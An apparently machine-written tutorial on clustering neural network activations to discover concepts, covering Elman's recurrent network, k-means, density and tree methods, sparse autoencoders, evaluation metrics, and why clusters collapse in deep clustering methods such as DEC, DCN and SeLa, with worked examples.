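# Finding Concepts in Neural Networks by Clustering Their Activations

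## What does it mean to find a concept by clustering activations?

A neural network turns an input, such as a word or a picture, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. For each input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation. These numbers depend on the network's weights, the strengths of the connections between layers, which are adjusted during training. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for, but inputs that the network treats alike tend to get similar lists. A researcher can therefore cluster the lists, which means sorting them into groups by similarity, and then look for what the inputs in each group have in common. A group has picked out a concept if a person can name the shared property and the network represents it in a recurring way.

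Cognitive scientists were clustering activations by the late 1980s. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a small network on strings from an artificial grammar, clustered its activations, and found that they carried information about the whole path through the grammar so far. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, did something similar with words. He trained a network to predict the next word of a sentence from a vocabulary of 29. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from templates such as "human noun, eating verb, food noun", and Elman joined them into one stream of about 27,500 words. Each word was represented as a list of 31 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1 in a position unique to that word, so the input for "cat" was no more similar to the input for "mouse" than to the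 input for "smash". The network had a layer of 150 units between input and output. With each new word it also received a copy of that layer's previous activation, which gave it a memory of the earlier words.

After six passes through the stream, Elman froze the weights, ran the text through once more and saved the middle layer's activation at every word. He averaged the activations for each word and arranged the 29 averages in a tree, where more similar averages join lower down. Verbs filled one main branch and nouns the other. The verbs split further by whether they need a direct object, can take one or never do. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, the animate ones into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small. Elman had not given the network these categories, but they were implicit in the word order. In his templates, for example, a dragon can smash a plate but a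 mouse cannot, and predicting the next word well depends on such differences.

Averaging can produce a tree like this even in a network that has learned nothing. Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that the activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and that words of one category tend to follow the same kinds of words, so the averages for two nouns could come out alike without any learning. Elman therefore ran a test Plate had proposed, which was to cluster all the individual activations. The network passed, since the upper part of the tree stayed the same and no occurrence of a word landed in another word's branch. But Elman reports no run with an untrained network, so the test doesn't settle how much of the split between nouns and verbs such a network would have shown.

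His experiment with an invented word shows how much the context contributes. He replaced "man" with "zog" in 10,000 new sentences, with the weights still frozen, and "zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had held. Training had never changed the connections from the input unit for "zog", so its position must have come from the words before it. *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, a later study of the same kind of network, found that many ways of measuring similarity between activations gave much the same clusters, which appeared to be implicit in the statistics of the training sequences. The middle layer therefore carries real regularities of the text, such as nouns and verbs, but showing that this is a result of training requires a further comparison.

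### Distance and k-means

An activation of 150 numbers is a point in a space of 150 dimensions, and two activations are similar if their points are close together. The usual measure is Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. For example, the points (1, 2) and (4, 6) are 5 apart. Another common choice, cosine similarity, compares only the directions of the two lists, so it treats (1, 2) and (2, 4) as identical. The same arithmetic applies to language models, which handle text in short pieces called tokens and produce one activation per token at each layer, often with thousands of entries.

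The simplest clustering method in wide use is k-means. The researcher picks a number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm looks for the grouping that minimises the total squared distance from each point to the mean of its cluster, the centroid:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{x \in C_j} \lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here $C_j$ is the *j*-th cluster and $\mu_j$ is its centroid. The algorithm alternates between assigning every point to the nearest centroid and moving each centroid to the mean of its points. It stops when the assignments no longer change.

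With the four points 0, 1, 9 and 10 and *k* = 2, placing the centroids at 0 and 1 is a poor start. In the first round, only the point 0 goes to the first centroid. The other three go to the second, which moves to their mean, about 6.67, and the total squared error is 48.7. The point 1 is now nearer to the first centroid, so it switches, and the centroids move to 0.5 and 9.5. Nothing changes after that. Each point is 0.5 from its centroid, so the total squared error is 4 × 0.25 = 1.0.

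The algorithm recovered from its bad start here, but it can fail to. For example, suppose four points are at the corners of a rectangle 4 wide and 1 high, and the centroids start at the middles of the two long sides. The algorithm assigns each centroid the two corners on its own side. The means stay where they are, so the algorithm stops with an error of 16, although grouping the corners by short side would give an error of 1. In practice, people run k-means from several starts and keep the result with the lowest error.

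Choosing *k* is harder, because the error nearly always falls as *k* grows. For the four points on the line, the lowest possible error is 82 with one cluster, 1.0 with two, 0.5 with three and 0 with four. A common solution is to plot these values and look for the bend, or elbow, which here is at two clusters. With three clusters, the algorithm has to split one of the pairs, and which pair it splits depends only on where it starts. Real activations rarely give such a sharp bend. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), a study of concepts in transformers (the type of network behind current language models), follows typical current practice. It uses Euclidean k-means with 1,000 clusters for the activations of single tokens and 50 for activations that summarise a whole input. It chose both numbers using an elbow curve as a guide, and used each centroid as the vector for one candidate concept.

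### Trees and dense regions

Agglomerative clustering, which Elman used, does not require choosing *k* in advance. Every point starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until one remains. On the four points, it joins 0 with 1 and 9 with 10, then merges the two pairs. The merges form a tree, and cutting it at different heights gives coarser or finer groups. In Elman's tree of single occurrences, with some exceptions, the branch for "boy" separated occurrences at the start of a sentence from those at the end, and the branch for "girl" divided the same way. "Noun", "boy" and "boy at the end of a sentence" are all groups in this tree, and the algorithm does not select one over the others.

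A third family of methods defines clusters as regions where points are dense, and leaves points in sparse regions unassigned. K-means, by contrast, assigns every point to a cluster. It will divide even a uniform spread of points into *k* clusters, so its output alone is weak evidence that the activations fall into groups.

Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, applied HDBSCAN, a density-based clustering algorithm, to summaries of the activations of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. With the settings that an earlier study had recommended, 73 to 95 percent of the images stayed outside every cluster. Other settings lowered that share. Their main subject was a network that decodes radio signals, whose raw activations gave no clusters at all. When they summarised the activations and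 tuned the algorithm to leave out as few points as possible, nearly everything fell into one large cluster. A two-dimensional map of the same data showed a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how strongly the signal stands out from the noise. K-means would have divided that band into segments, and someone could have named them "weak signal" and "strong signal" even though they matched no boundary in the network. The lack of clusters in the raw activations is harder to interpret, because a density method that finds nothing may have missed real groups. Tuononen, Vu and colleagues suspect the number of dimensions, since distances between points become more alike as dimensions multiply, which makes dense regions hard to detect.

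Some newer methods fix a distance threshold instead of the number of clusters. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies one such method to language models. The method processes a stream of activations and groups those that lie within a set distance of an example it has already processed. That example, which is an actual activation rather than a mean, represents the region around it.

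### One cluster per point, or several

K-means makes hard assignments, meaning that each point belongs to exactly one cluster. A soft assignment gives each point a probability for every cluster. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Clustering* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a widespread formula that, in its simplest form, makes the probability proportional to $1/(1 + d^2)$, where *d* is the distance to the centroid. With centroids at 0.5 and 9.5, a point at 4 gets a probability of 0.70 for the first cluster and 0.30 for the second, while a point at 1 gets 0.98 and 0.02. Assigning each point to its most probable cluster turns a soft assignment into a hard one. Soft assignments matter when a network has to learn from them, because training works by small adjustments and a hard label can't change gradually as a probability can.

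The probabilities in a soft assignment add up to 1, however, so they represent uncertainty about which cluster a token belongs to, not membership in several. A token can be Italian and also part of a recipe, but no single cluster represents both unless the method happens to form one for Italian recipes.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) drops this restriction. It is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the network they are studying. An encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$ that is almost all zeros. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = W f(x) + b$, a weighted sum of a few columns of the matrix $W$ plus a fixed offset $b$. Each column is a direction in the activation space. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ plus a penalty that grows with the number of nonzero entries in $f(x)$, or with their sum in older versions.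 K-means is the extreme case in which each activation gets only one entry from the list. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the smallest model, they used sets of 16,000 or 65,000 directions, with a target of 80 or 160 active directions for each token. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers use SAEs because single units often respond to unrelated things. One unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

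### Scoring clusters against known classes

When the true classes of the points are known, two measures are standard, and *Beyond Looking Up, Try Looking Around* (2026), on grouping short texts, still relies on both. Clustering accuracy matches clusters to classes one to one, in whichever way gives the best result, and counts the share of points that come out right:

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \max_{g} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{y_i = g(c_i)\}$$

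$N$ is the number of points, $y_i$ is the true class of point *i*, $c_i$ is its cluster, and $g$ is a matching of clusters to classes. Suppose we cluster three nouns and three verbs, and cluster A contains all the nouns and one verb, while cluster B contains the other two verbs. The best matching pairs A with nouns and B with verbs, which gives an accuracy of 5/6, or about 0.83.

Normalized mutual information (NMI) needs no matching. It measures how much knowing a point's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its class, and scales the answer to lie between 0 and 1:

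$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(Y;C)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,[H(Y) + H(C)]}$$

$H$ is the entropy of a grouping, which measures the uncertainty about which group a randomly chosen point is in. $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing a point's group in one grouping reduces the uncertainty about its group in the other. Renaming the clusters does not change the NMI. For the six words, the NMI is 0.48.

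If each of the six words is in its own cluster, the grouping doesn't help tell nouns from verbs. Accuracy drops to 0.33, because only two clusters can be matched to a class and every point in a leftover cluster counts as an error (*Deep Image Category Discovery using a Transferred Similarity Function*, 2016). But the NMI rises to 0.56, above the score of the nearly correct grouping. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) uses the same extreme case to show that NMI is biased, since one cluster per point always gives the highest possible mutual information, whatever the true classes are. In its tests on networks with known communities, the usual versions of NMI favoured algorithms that found too many groups. Papers also use different denominators, and some take the geometric mean of the two entropies,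 which would raise the useless grouping's score to 0.62. NMI scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula and similar numbers of clusters.

Both measures need a list of true classes. Someone who groups a language model's activations into 1,000 clusters has no such list, and a cluster that matches nothing on an existing list may still be a concept. A high score shows that the distinction between classes can be recovered from the activations, but it doesn't show that the network uses that distinction.

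### Frozen and changing features

Elman clustered the activations after the network had finished learning, so the points were fixed. Using another distance or clustering algorithm would not have changed the network's word predictions, so a poor clustering in this setting describes the network badly but does not affect how it works.

In deep clustering, the features (the properties of the input that the activations encode) change while the clusters form. Zhou and colleagues use DeepCluster as their representative example. It runs k-means on an image network's current activations, trains the network to predict the cluster assignments as if they were true labels (pseudo-labels), and then clusters the new activations. Other methods update the network and the clusters together at every step, often representing each cluster by a learned vector, called a prototype, instead of a computed mean. Deep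 clustering can teach the network features that group well, which ordinary training doesn't aim to do. But early clusters are inaccurate, and the network learns from their errors, which carry over into later clusters. Many of these methods therefore start from a network that has already had some training.

A low error also means something different when training can move the points. If the points 0, 1, 9 and 10 are fixed, the lowest error two clusters can reach is 1.0. A network that can move the points can reach zero by mapping all four inputs to the same point, a failure called cluster collapse. Even without collapse, cluster 3 may contain different images later in training, which is called label drift. The training objective partly creates these clusters, so they are weak evidence of how the network would have arranged its inputs without that objective. Studying what an existing network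 has learned requires keeping its weights fixed, because training it on its own clusters would change what it has learned.

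## Why do clusters collapse when the features are learned with them?

With fixed activations, the k-means error falls only when the algorithm finds a better grouping. Deep clustering can also lower the error by changing the encoder, the network that turns inputs into activations. The points 0, 1, 9 and 10 from the earlier example have an error of 1.0 when the centroids are at 0.5 and 9.5. If the encoder multiplies every activation by 0.1, the points move to 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1. Each point is now 0.05 from its centroid, so the error is 4 × 0.0025 = 0.01. The groups are the same and no easier to tell apart, because the gap between them has shrunk by the same factor as their width.

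Nothing stops the shrinking at 0.1. Multiplying the activations by *s* multiplies the error by *s*², so a smaller *s* always gives a lower error. For an encoder $f_W$ with weights $W$, the loss (the quantity that training tries to lower) is

$$L(W,\mu) = \sum_{i} \min_j \lVert f_W(x_i) - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

The k-means loss is a sum of squared distances, so it can't go below zero. A network reaches zero on any dataset if it maps every input to the same point and a centroid is there. Any ordinary network can do this by setting the weights of its last layer to zero, so that it outputs only a constant offset. *Towards K-means-friendly Spaces* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2016) points out that this trivial solution is always available to a method that trains a network on a clustering loss alone.

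The error can be zero even if the points don't all collapse into one cluster. A flexible enough encoder can send 0 and 9 to one point and 1 and 10 to another, which gives two clusters of equal size with no error, but both clusters are wrong. Ordinary training tends towards such solutions because the derivative of the loss with respect to an activation $z$ is $2(z-\mu)$, so each step moves the activation towards its current centroid $\mu$, whether or not it belongs there. No term in the loss keeps different clusters apart.

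Shrinking the activations may be fairly harmless by itself. Moradi Fard, Thonet and Gaussier (2018), in *Deep k-Means*, observe that it can lower the clustering loss even when a decoder has to rebuild each input from its activation, because the decoder can scale the activations back up. They added a penalty on large weights to prevent this, saw no difference in their results and dropped it. The damage comes when the encoder discards differences between inputs, because no decoder can restore them.

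Other losses have the same problem. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018), which introduced DeepCluster, notes that a classifier that also chooses its own labels gets its lowest loss by putting everything in one cluster, even with linear models. *Deep clustering* (Jabi, Pedersoli and colleagues, 2018) proves that several losses based on cluster probabilities are equivalent to a soft version of k-means under mild conditions, although they look unrelated to it.

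### Deep Embedded Clustering

*Unsupervised Deep Embedding for Clustering Analysis* (Xie, Girshick and Farhadi, 2015) introduced Deep Embedded Clustering (DEC), the starting point for much of the later work. DEC first trains an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each input to 10 numbers and a decoder reconstructs the input from them. It then discards the decoder and runs k-means on the encoder's output activations for all the inputs to place the first centroids.

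The clustering phase then repeats two steps. The first uses the soft-assignment formula from the previous section, which makes the probability $q_{ij}$ that point *i* belongs to cluster *j* proportional to $1/(1+d^2)$. This function is the kernel of Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom. It falls off slowly with distance, so even a distant centroid keeps some influence on a point. From these probabilities DEC computes a sharper set, the target distribution:

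$$p_{ij} = \frac{q_{ij}^2/f_j}{\sum_{j'} q_{ij'}^2/f_{j'}}, \qquad f_j = \sum_i q_{ij}$$

Squaring makes large probabilities larger relative to small ones. Dividing by $f_j$, the total probability that cluster *j* has collected, weakens the pull of big clusters. In the other step, DEC adjusts the encoder and the centroids to bring $q$ closer to $p$, by lowering the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

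$$L = \sum_i\sum_j p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

This quantity is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. Training stops when fewer than 0.1 percent of the points change cluster between checks.

Suppose the activations are 0, 1, 4, 9 and 10, with centroids at 0.5 and 9.5. The point at 4 again has probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. The totals $f_1$ and $f_2$ are 2.70 and 2.30, so its targets are 0.83 and 0.17. The encoder therefore learns to move this point towards 0.5 and away from 9.5. If the input really belongs with 9 and 10, this step makes the wrong assignment more confident, and the next target will be sharper still. Xie and colleagues state that the method assumes the initial high-confidence assignments are mostly correct.

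Dividing by $f_j$ doesn't remove the trivial solution. If the encoder sends all *n* inputs to one point, every input has the same assignment probabilities $q_j$, and $f_j = nq_j$. Then $q_j^2/f_j = q_j/n$, and after normalising, the target is $q_j$ again, so the loss is zero wherever the centroids are. The formula has no derivation that might have ruled this out, and Jabi and colleagues remark that it was found by experiment. DEC avoids collapse mainly because the autoencoder has already spread the inputs out before the clustering loss is applied.

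The results fit this reading. On MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, k-means reached a clustering accuracy of 53.5 percent on the raw pixels and 81.8 percent on the autoencoder's activations. The clustering phase raised this to 84.3 percent, so most of the improvement came before any clustering loss was used. On 685,071 Reuters news stories in four categories, the clustering phase raised accuracy from 72.0 to 75.6 percent. The DEC figures are the best of nine settings, and choosing the best setting requires the true labels.

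The clustering phase can also damage the features it starts from. In *Improved Deep Embedded Clustering with Local Structure Preservation*, Guo, Gao and colleagues compared DEC on MNIST with a version that keeps the decoder during clustering. DEC ended with a lower clustering loss but lower accuracy, 86.6 against 88.1 percent in their runs. In their plots, the digits 4 and 9 were still separable before the clustering phase, and DEC mixed them completely. The version with a decoder separated them better, though not fully. Because 4s and 9s look alike, many of them start out between two centroids, where the sharpened target is least reliable. Without the decoder, no term in the loss penalizes activations that stop describing the input.

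Mrabah, Bouguessa and Ksantini (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Embedded Clustering*, call the underlying problem feature randomness. A large network can fit entirely random labels, so it can also fit the wrong part of its pseudo-labels, which requires learning features that group unrelated inputs. They propose measuring this by the cosine of the angle between the gradient computed from the pseudo-labels and the one computed from the true labels. A value near 1 means the pseudo-labels are changing the network in the way true labels would. The measure can help diagnose the problem on labelled test data, but someone clustering unlabelled data can't compute it. Miklautz, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Reclustering Barrier in Centroid-based Deep Clustering*, found a related pattern across centroid-based methods, in which accuracy rises quickly and then stalls because the network commits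 too early to its first clusters. Periodically rerunning the clustering step was not enough to overcome this.

### The Deep Clustering Network

Yang and colleagues designed their Deep Clustering Network (DCN) around the trivial solution. Its loss adds the k-means error to a reconstruction error, which a network that ignores its input can't make small:

$$\sum_i \left( \lVert g(f(x_i)) - x_i \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert f(x_i) - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2 \right)$$

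Here $f$ is the encoder, $g$ is the decoder, $c(i)$ is the cluster of input *i*, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the clustering part. DCN's hard assignments have no gradient, so Yang and colleagues alternate between updating the network and updating the clusters. They first pretrain the autoencoder and run k-means on its activations. Then they update the weights while keeping the assignments and centroids fixed. Next, they assign each input to its nearest centroid and move that centroid a fraction $1/c$ of the way towards the input, where *c* is the number of inputs the cluster has already received. Centroids therefore move less as their clusters grow. With 4 earlier inputs, a centroid at 0.5 moves to 0.75 when a new activation arrives at 1.5. With 100 earlier inputs, it moves only to 0.51.

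One test of whether the decoder is needed started with four well-separated clusters of 2,500 points in two dimensions and passed them through a random nonlinear function into 100 dimensions, which hid the clusters. DCN recovered a clean two-dimensional layout. DCN without its reconstruction term and DEC both produced four tight groups whose membership was arbitrary. This is the same failure as in the example where 0 and 9 shared a cluster. Comparing the groups with the true labels revealed it, but a low loss or a tidy plot would not have.

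On news stories from the four largest topics of a Reuters collection, DCN's clustering accuracy was 80 percent and DEC's was 38 percent, well below the 70 percent of k-means on the word counts. With 20 topics, DEC's accuracy fell to 14 percent. Yang and colleagues suggest that very unequal topic sizes and trivial solutions may have caused this, but they ran no experiment to separate the two. Xie and colleagues had tested unequal sizes by thinning MNIST until the largest class was ten times the size of the smallest. DEC's accuracy dropped to 70.1 percent, still above the 66.8 percent of k-means on the autoencoder's activations. DEC had also done well on the four Reuters categories in its own paper, where the largest held 43 percent of the stories. Unequal sizes therefore don't always make DEC fail, and its failure on the similar collection looks like a result of where training started or how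 the data were prepared.

Joint training helps less than the gap suggests. K-means on the activations of a frozen autoencoder scored 0.79 on the four topics, compared with 0.80 for DCN. On raw MNIST, the scores were 0.80 for k-means and 0.83 for DCN. Some recent work accepts the slightly lower score and keeps the two steps separate. In *Autoencoder Based Deep Clustering of Point Clouds*, Alfares, Yang and colleagues (2026) train an encoder for three-dimensional shapes on reconstruction only, freeze it and then run k-means, because joint training lets the encoder lower the loss by sending everything to one point. Joint training remains common. *Deep Clustering with Associative Memories* (2026) describes pretraining followed by a combined loss as the usual recipe, and notes that the weight between the two parts of that loss is hard to set.

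### Forms of collapse

In the simplest form of collapse, all points end up in one cluster. This can happen because the encoder gives every input the same activation, or because one centroid is the nearest to every activation even though the activations differ. *Unifying Self-Supervised Clustering and Energy-Based Models* (2024) calls the first failure representational collapse and the second cluster collapse, and proves that a loss term that prevents one can still allow the other.

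More often, a few clusters hold most of the points and the rest are nearly empty. This state tends to reinforce itself. If 95 of 100 images have the pseudo-label 1, a network that always predicts 1 is right 95 percent of the time and gains little by learning what sets the other five apart. With DCN's update rule, a centroid moves only when a point joins its cluster, so an empty cluster stays where it is unless the features happen to drift towards it. K-means on fixed points can also leave clusters nearly empty after a bad start, but the points don't then move and make the imbalance worse. Chazan, Gannot and Goldberger (2018), in *Deep Clustering based on a Mixture of Autoencoders*, gave each cluster its own autoencoder, so that sending everything to one cluster would raise the reconstruction error. When they removed the network that chooses among the autoencoders and used whichever rebuilt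 the input best, some autoencoders still had no inputs by the end of training. In a subtler failure, partial prototype collapse, many prototypes become nearly identical while the points still look evenly spread over them.

Soft assignments can also hide a collapse. Many methods try to prevent collapse by giving every cluster the same average probability over a batch, the group of inputs that the network processes in one training step. *Hard Regularization to Prevent Deep Online Clustering Collapse without Data Augmentation* (Mahon and Lukasiewicz, 2023) shows why this can fail. Suppose four inputs each have probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 for three clusters. The averages are almost equal, with an entropy of 1.58 bits, about the maximum for three clusters. But the first cluster is the most probable for every input, so the hard assignments put all four inputs there and have an entropy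 of 0.

In their other example, two inputs have a probability of 0.98 for the first cluster. The other two are split almost evenly between the first cluster and another, with one slightly more likely to be in the second (0.50 to 0.49) and one slightly more likely to be in the third. The average probabilities are lopsided, with an entropy of 1.1 bits, but the hard assignments use all three clusters and have an entropy of 1.5 bits. A rule that rewards even averages would score the collapsed batch higher than this one.

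Mahon and Lukasiewicz then checked whether trained networks behave this way. They trained a small network on five datasets with four existing safeguards and with their own. The Sinkhorn–Knopp method forces the average probabilities in each batch to be equal. Another method adds a reward for high entropy of the averages, and a third penalises the sum of their squares. Concrete k-means is a soft k-means with a decoder. For each, they measured the KL divergence between the cluster sizes and the true class sizes, once with soft and once with hard assignments. The results for FashionMNIST, 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes, show the pattern:

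| Safeguard | Divergence, soft | Divergence, hard | Clustering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinkhorn–Knopp | 0.00 | 0.47 | 25.1% |
| Entropy reward | 0.69 | 0.99 | 25.5% |
| Sum of squares | 0.17 | 2.30 | 10.0% |
| Concrete k-means | 0.02 | 1.32 | 22.0% |
| Mahon and Lukasiewicz | 0.04 | 0.04 | 59.3% |

With ten equal classes, a divergence of 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10) means that every image is in the same cluster. The sum-of-squares method had therefore collapsed completely, although its average probabilities were close to even. The exact sizes of these divergences may not be reliable, because the paper gives different values for the same quantity elsewhere, including zeros for networks that had put everything in one cluster. The accuracies don't depend on that measure, and they support the same conclusion.

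Their remedy, combination assignment, penalizes crowded clusters when assigning a batch. The score for putting a point in cluster *k* is its squared distance to the centroid plus a constant times $\log(n_k+1)$, where $n_k$ is the number of points from the batch already in the cluster. The algorithm repeatedly picks the lowest-scoring pair of an unassigned point and a cluster, then updates the count. Suppose four points all have a squared distance of 1.0 to centroid A and 1.5 to centroid B, and the constant is 1. The nearest-centroid rule would put all four in A. With the penalty, the first goes to A, which raises A's score to 1.69, so the second goes to B. The last two go to A, with scores of 1.69 and 2.10 against 2.19 for B. The penalty therefore reduces crowding without forcing the clusters to be equal in size. Training then updates the encoder and the centroids using the distances between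 the points and their assigned centroids.

At test time the penalty is gone, and each point goes to the nearest centroid. Cluster sizes still stayed close to the true class sizes on most of the datasets, so training had changed the features and centroids. Without any safeguard, accuracy was 10 percent on the datasets with ten classes, the same as guessing. Combination assignment had the highest accuracy on all five datasets, but it was still low on harder images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it reached 21.7 percent, against 18.6 for the best alternative. Mahon and Lukasiewicz used a small network and deliberately left out the altered copies of images that stronger methods rely on. The method also needs an estimate of the true cluster sizes. In tests with unequal classes they supplied one, and accuracy held up on the image sets. On recordings from body-worn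 motion sensors, it fell from 57.5 to 39.2 percent as the imbalance grew.

Their data also include a case where the clusters were bad but the features were good. Concrete k-means reached a clustering accuracy of only 15.2 percent on CIFAR-10, but a linear classifier trained on its activations with the true labels reached 40.2 percent, more than the 35.5 percent for combination assignment. The activations contained differences between the classes that the cluster assignments did not reflect.

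## What keeps the clusters from collapsing?

The decoder in concrete k-means prevented collapse in the activations but not in the clusters. Other safeguards are meant to keep the cluster assignments spread out. Each one rules out some collapsed states but allows others, some of which are common in trained networks.

### Reconstruction

A reconstruction loss like DCN's discourages collapse. Suppose the inputs are now 0, 1, 9 and 10. If the encoder gives all four the same activation, the decoder can return only one number for all of them. The best number is 5, which gives a total squared error of 25 + 16 + 16 + 25 = 82. An encoder that copies its input has no reconstruction error and a k-means error of 1.0 with two clusters. Full collapse therefore lowers the clustering loss by 1.0 and raises the reconstruction loss by 82.

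Guo and colleagues' version of DEC, Improved Deep Embedded Clustering (IDEC), adds the two losses as $L = L_r + \gamma L_c$, where $L_r$ is the reconstruction loss and $L_c$ is DEC's clustering loss. They set $\gamma$ to 0.1 after trying seven values between 0.01 and 1. Besides the gain on MNIST, accuracy rose from 74.1 to 76.1 percent on USPS, a set of 9,298 handwritten digits, and from 73.7 to 75.6 percent on 10,000 Reuters stories. Accuracy did not improve when they set $\gamma$ to 0 and kept training only the autoencoder, because the decoder preserves information but the clustering loss is needed to group the data.

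A reconstruction loss doesn't depend on the clusters, though. If the encoder copies its input and the centroids are at 5 and 100, all four points belong to the first cluster and the reconstruction error is still zero. With hard assignments, the second cluster stays empty. Zhou and colleagues make the related criticism that autoencoders process each input separately and largely ignore the relations between inputs.

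Ghasedi Dizaji, Herandi and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Clustering via Joint Convolutional Autoencoder Embedding and Relative Entropy Minimization*, added a safeguard for the assignments. Their method, DEPICT, keeps a decoder and also puts a softmax layer on the encoder. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. As in DEC, the network learns to match targets that come from its own predictions. The loss also has a penalty that grows as the average cluster frequencies in the targets move away from uniform. After a small approximation, this leads to the target

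$$q_{ik} \propto \frac{p_{ik}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i'} p_{i'k}}}$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the predicted probability that input *i* belongs to cluster *k*. With ten inputs, cluster 1 might have collected a total probability of 9 and cluster 2 a total of 1. An input with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 then gets 0.6/3 = 0.2 and 0.4/1 = 0.4, which become targets of 0.33 and 0.67. The correction has moved the input to the smaller cluster.

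The penalty depends only on the total probability assigned to each cluster. If all the weights of the softmax layer are zero, every input has the same probability for every cluster. The cluster frequencies are then uniform and the targets equal the predictions, so the clustering loss is zero, and the decoder can still rebuild every input. The loss does not exclude this state, but DEPICT keeps training from starting near it by taking its first targets from an ordinary clustering algorithm.

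### Mutual information

Mutual information does exclude it, because it takes account of how confident each individual assignment is. Between the cluster *y* and the input *i*, it is

$$I(y;i) = H(y) - H(y \mid i)$$

The first term, the marginal entropy, measures how evenly the inputs as a whole are spread over the clusters. The second is the average entropy of a single input's probabilities. With ten clusters, the marginal entropy is ln 10 = 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms) when the clusters are balanced, and 0 when one cluster has everything. Four cases show how the terms combine:

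| State of the ten clusters | Marginal entropy | Average entropy per input | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input is certainly in the same cluster | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every input has probability 0.1 for each cluster | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Half the inputs are in one cluster, the rest spread evenly over nine | 1.79 | 0 | 1.79 |
| The clusters are equal and every input is certain | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |

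Rewarding the marginal entropy alone would give the maximum score to the second case and to Mahon and Lukasiewicz's example of four inputs, each assigned to every cluster with equal probability, even though the mutual information between inputs and clusters in that example is zero.

A high score still doesn't mean that the clusters are sensible. Randomly assigning 1,000 images to ten clusters of 100 also gives a mutual information of 2.30. Many methods therefore measure mutual information between the cluster assignments of two altered copies of the same image, such as two crops with changed colours. To score well, the network has to put both copies in the same cluster, and for crops it hasn't seen before, it can do this only by using something the copies share.

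Altered copies of an image may share only trivial features. Darlow and Storkey (2020) point out in *DHOG* that average colour often survives the alterations and is much easier to compute than the type of object. With two balanced clusters, the mutual information is 0.69 nats if the copies always agree and 0.37 if they agree 90 percent of the time. If a network can already sort images reliably by colour, its score would have to fall before it could start sorting them by object.

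Darlow and Storkey's method lets the network find the easy grouping and then makes it look for others. The network has eight outputs, each a separate clustering. Each output maximises the mutual information between altered copies of an image and minimises its mutual information with the outputs before it. Accuracy rose by 4.3 percentage points over the best earlier result on CIFAR-10 and by 7.2 points on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Darlow and Storkey also changed how the copies are made, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the extra outputs. But they found groupings with higher mutual information than ordinary training had reached, so ordinary training had been stopping early at an easy solution.

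### Equal partition

Balance can also be a strict requirement. *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* (Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi, 2019) introduces SeLa, a method that trains a classifier on labels it chooses itself. To prevent full collapse, SeLa must give each of its *K* labels to exactly *N/K* of the *N* images. Among the labellings that meet this condition, it picks the one that agrees best with the network's current predictions.

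This is an optimal transport problem, like finding the cheapest way to ship goods from many warehouses to a few shops of fixed capacity. Solving it exactly for a million images takes too long, so SeLa uses the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which approximates the solution by rescaling a matrix with a row for each point and a column for each cluster. Larger entries mean better matches. With four points and two clusters, each row should add up to 1 and each column to 2. Each round divides every column by its total and multiplies it by 2, then divides every row by its total.

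| Point | Starting scores | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 1 | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.74, 0.26 |
| B | 8, 1 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.58, 0.42 |
| C | 4, 1 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.41, 0.59 |
| D | 2, 1 | 0.21, 0.79 | 0.26, 0.74 |
| Column totals | 30, 4 | 1.76, 2.24 | 2.00, 2.00 |

For point A, the first column gives 2 × 16/30 = 1.07 and the second gives 2 × 1/4 = 0.50. Dividing both by their sum, 1.57, gives 0.68 and 0.32. All four points match cluster 1 better at the start, so choosing the best match for each would put them all in cluster 1. After three rounds, C and D lean towards cluster 2, because A and B match cluster 1 even better than C and D do.

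If the encoder gives all four inputs the same activation, every row is the same, for example (16, 1). The columns then add up to 64 and 4, and rescaling turns each 16 into 2 × 16/64 = 0.5 and each 1 into 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. Each row now adds up to 1 and each column to 2, so the constraint holds exactly even though the algorithm hasn't separated the points into clusters. Any other row shared by all the points gives the same result.

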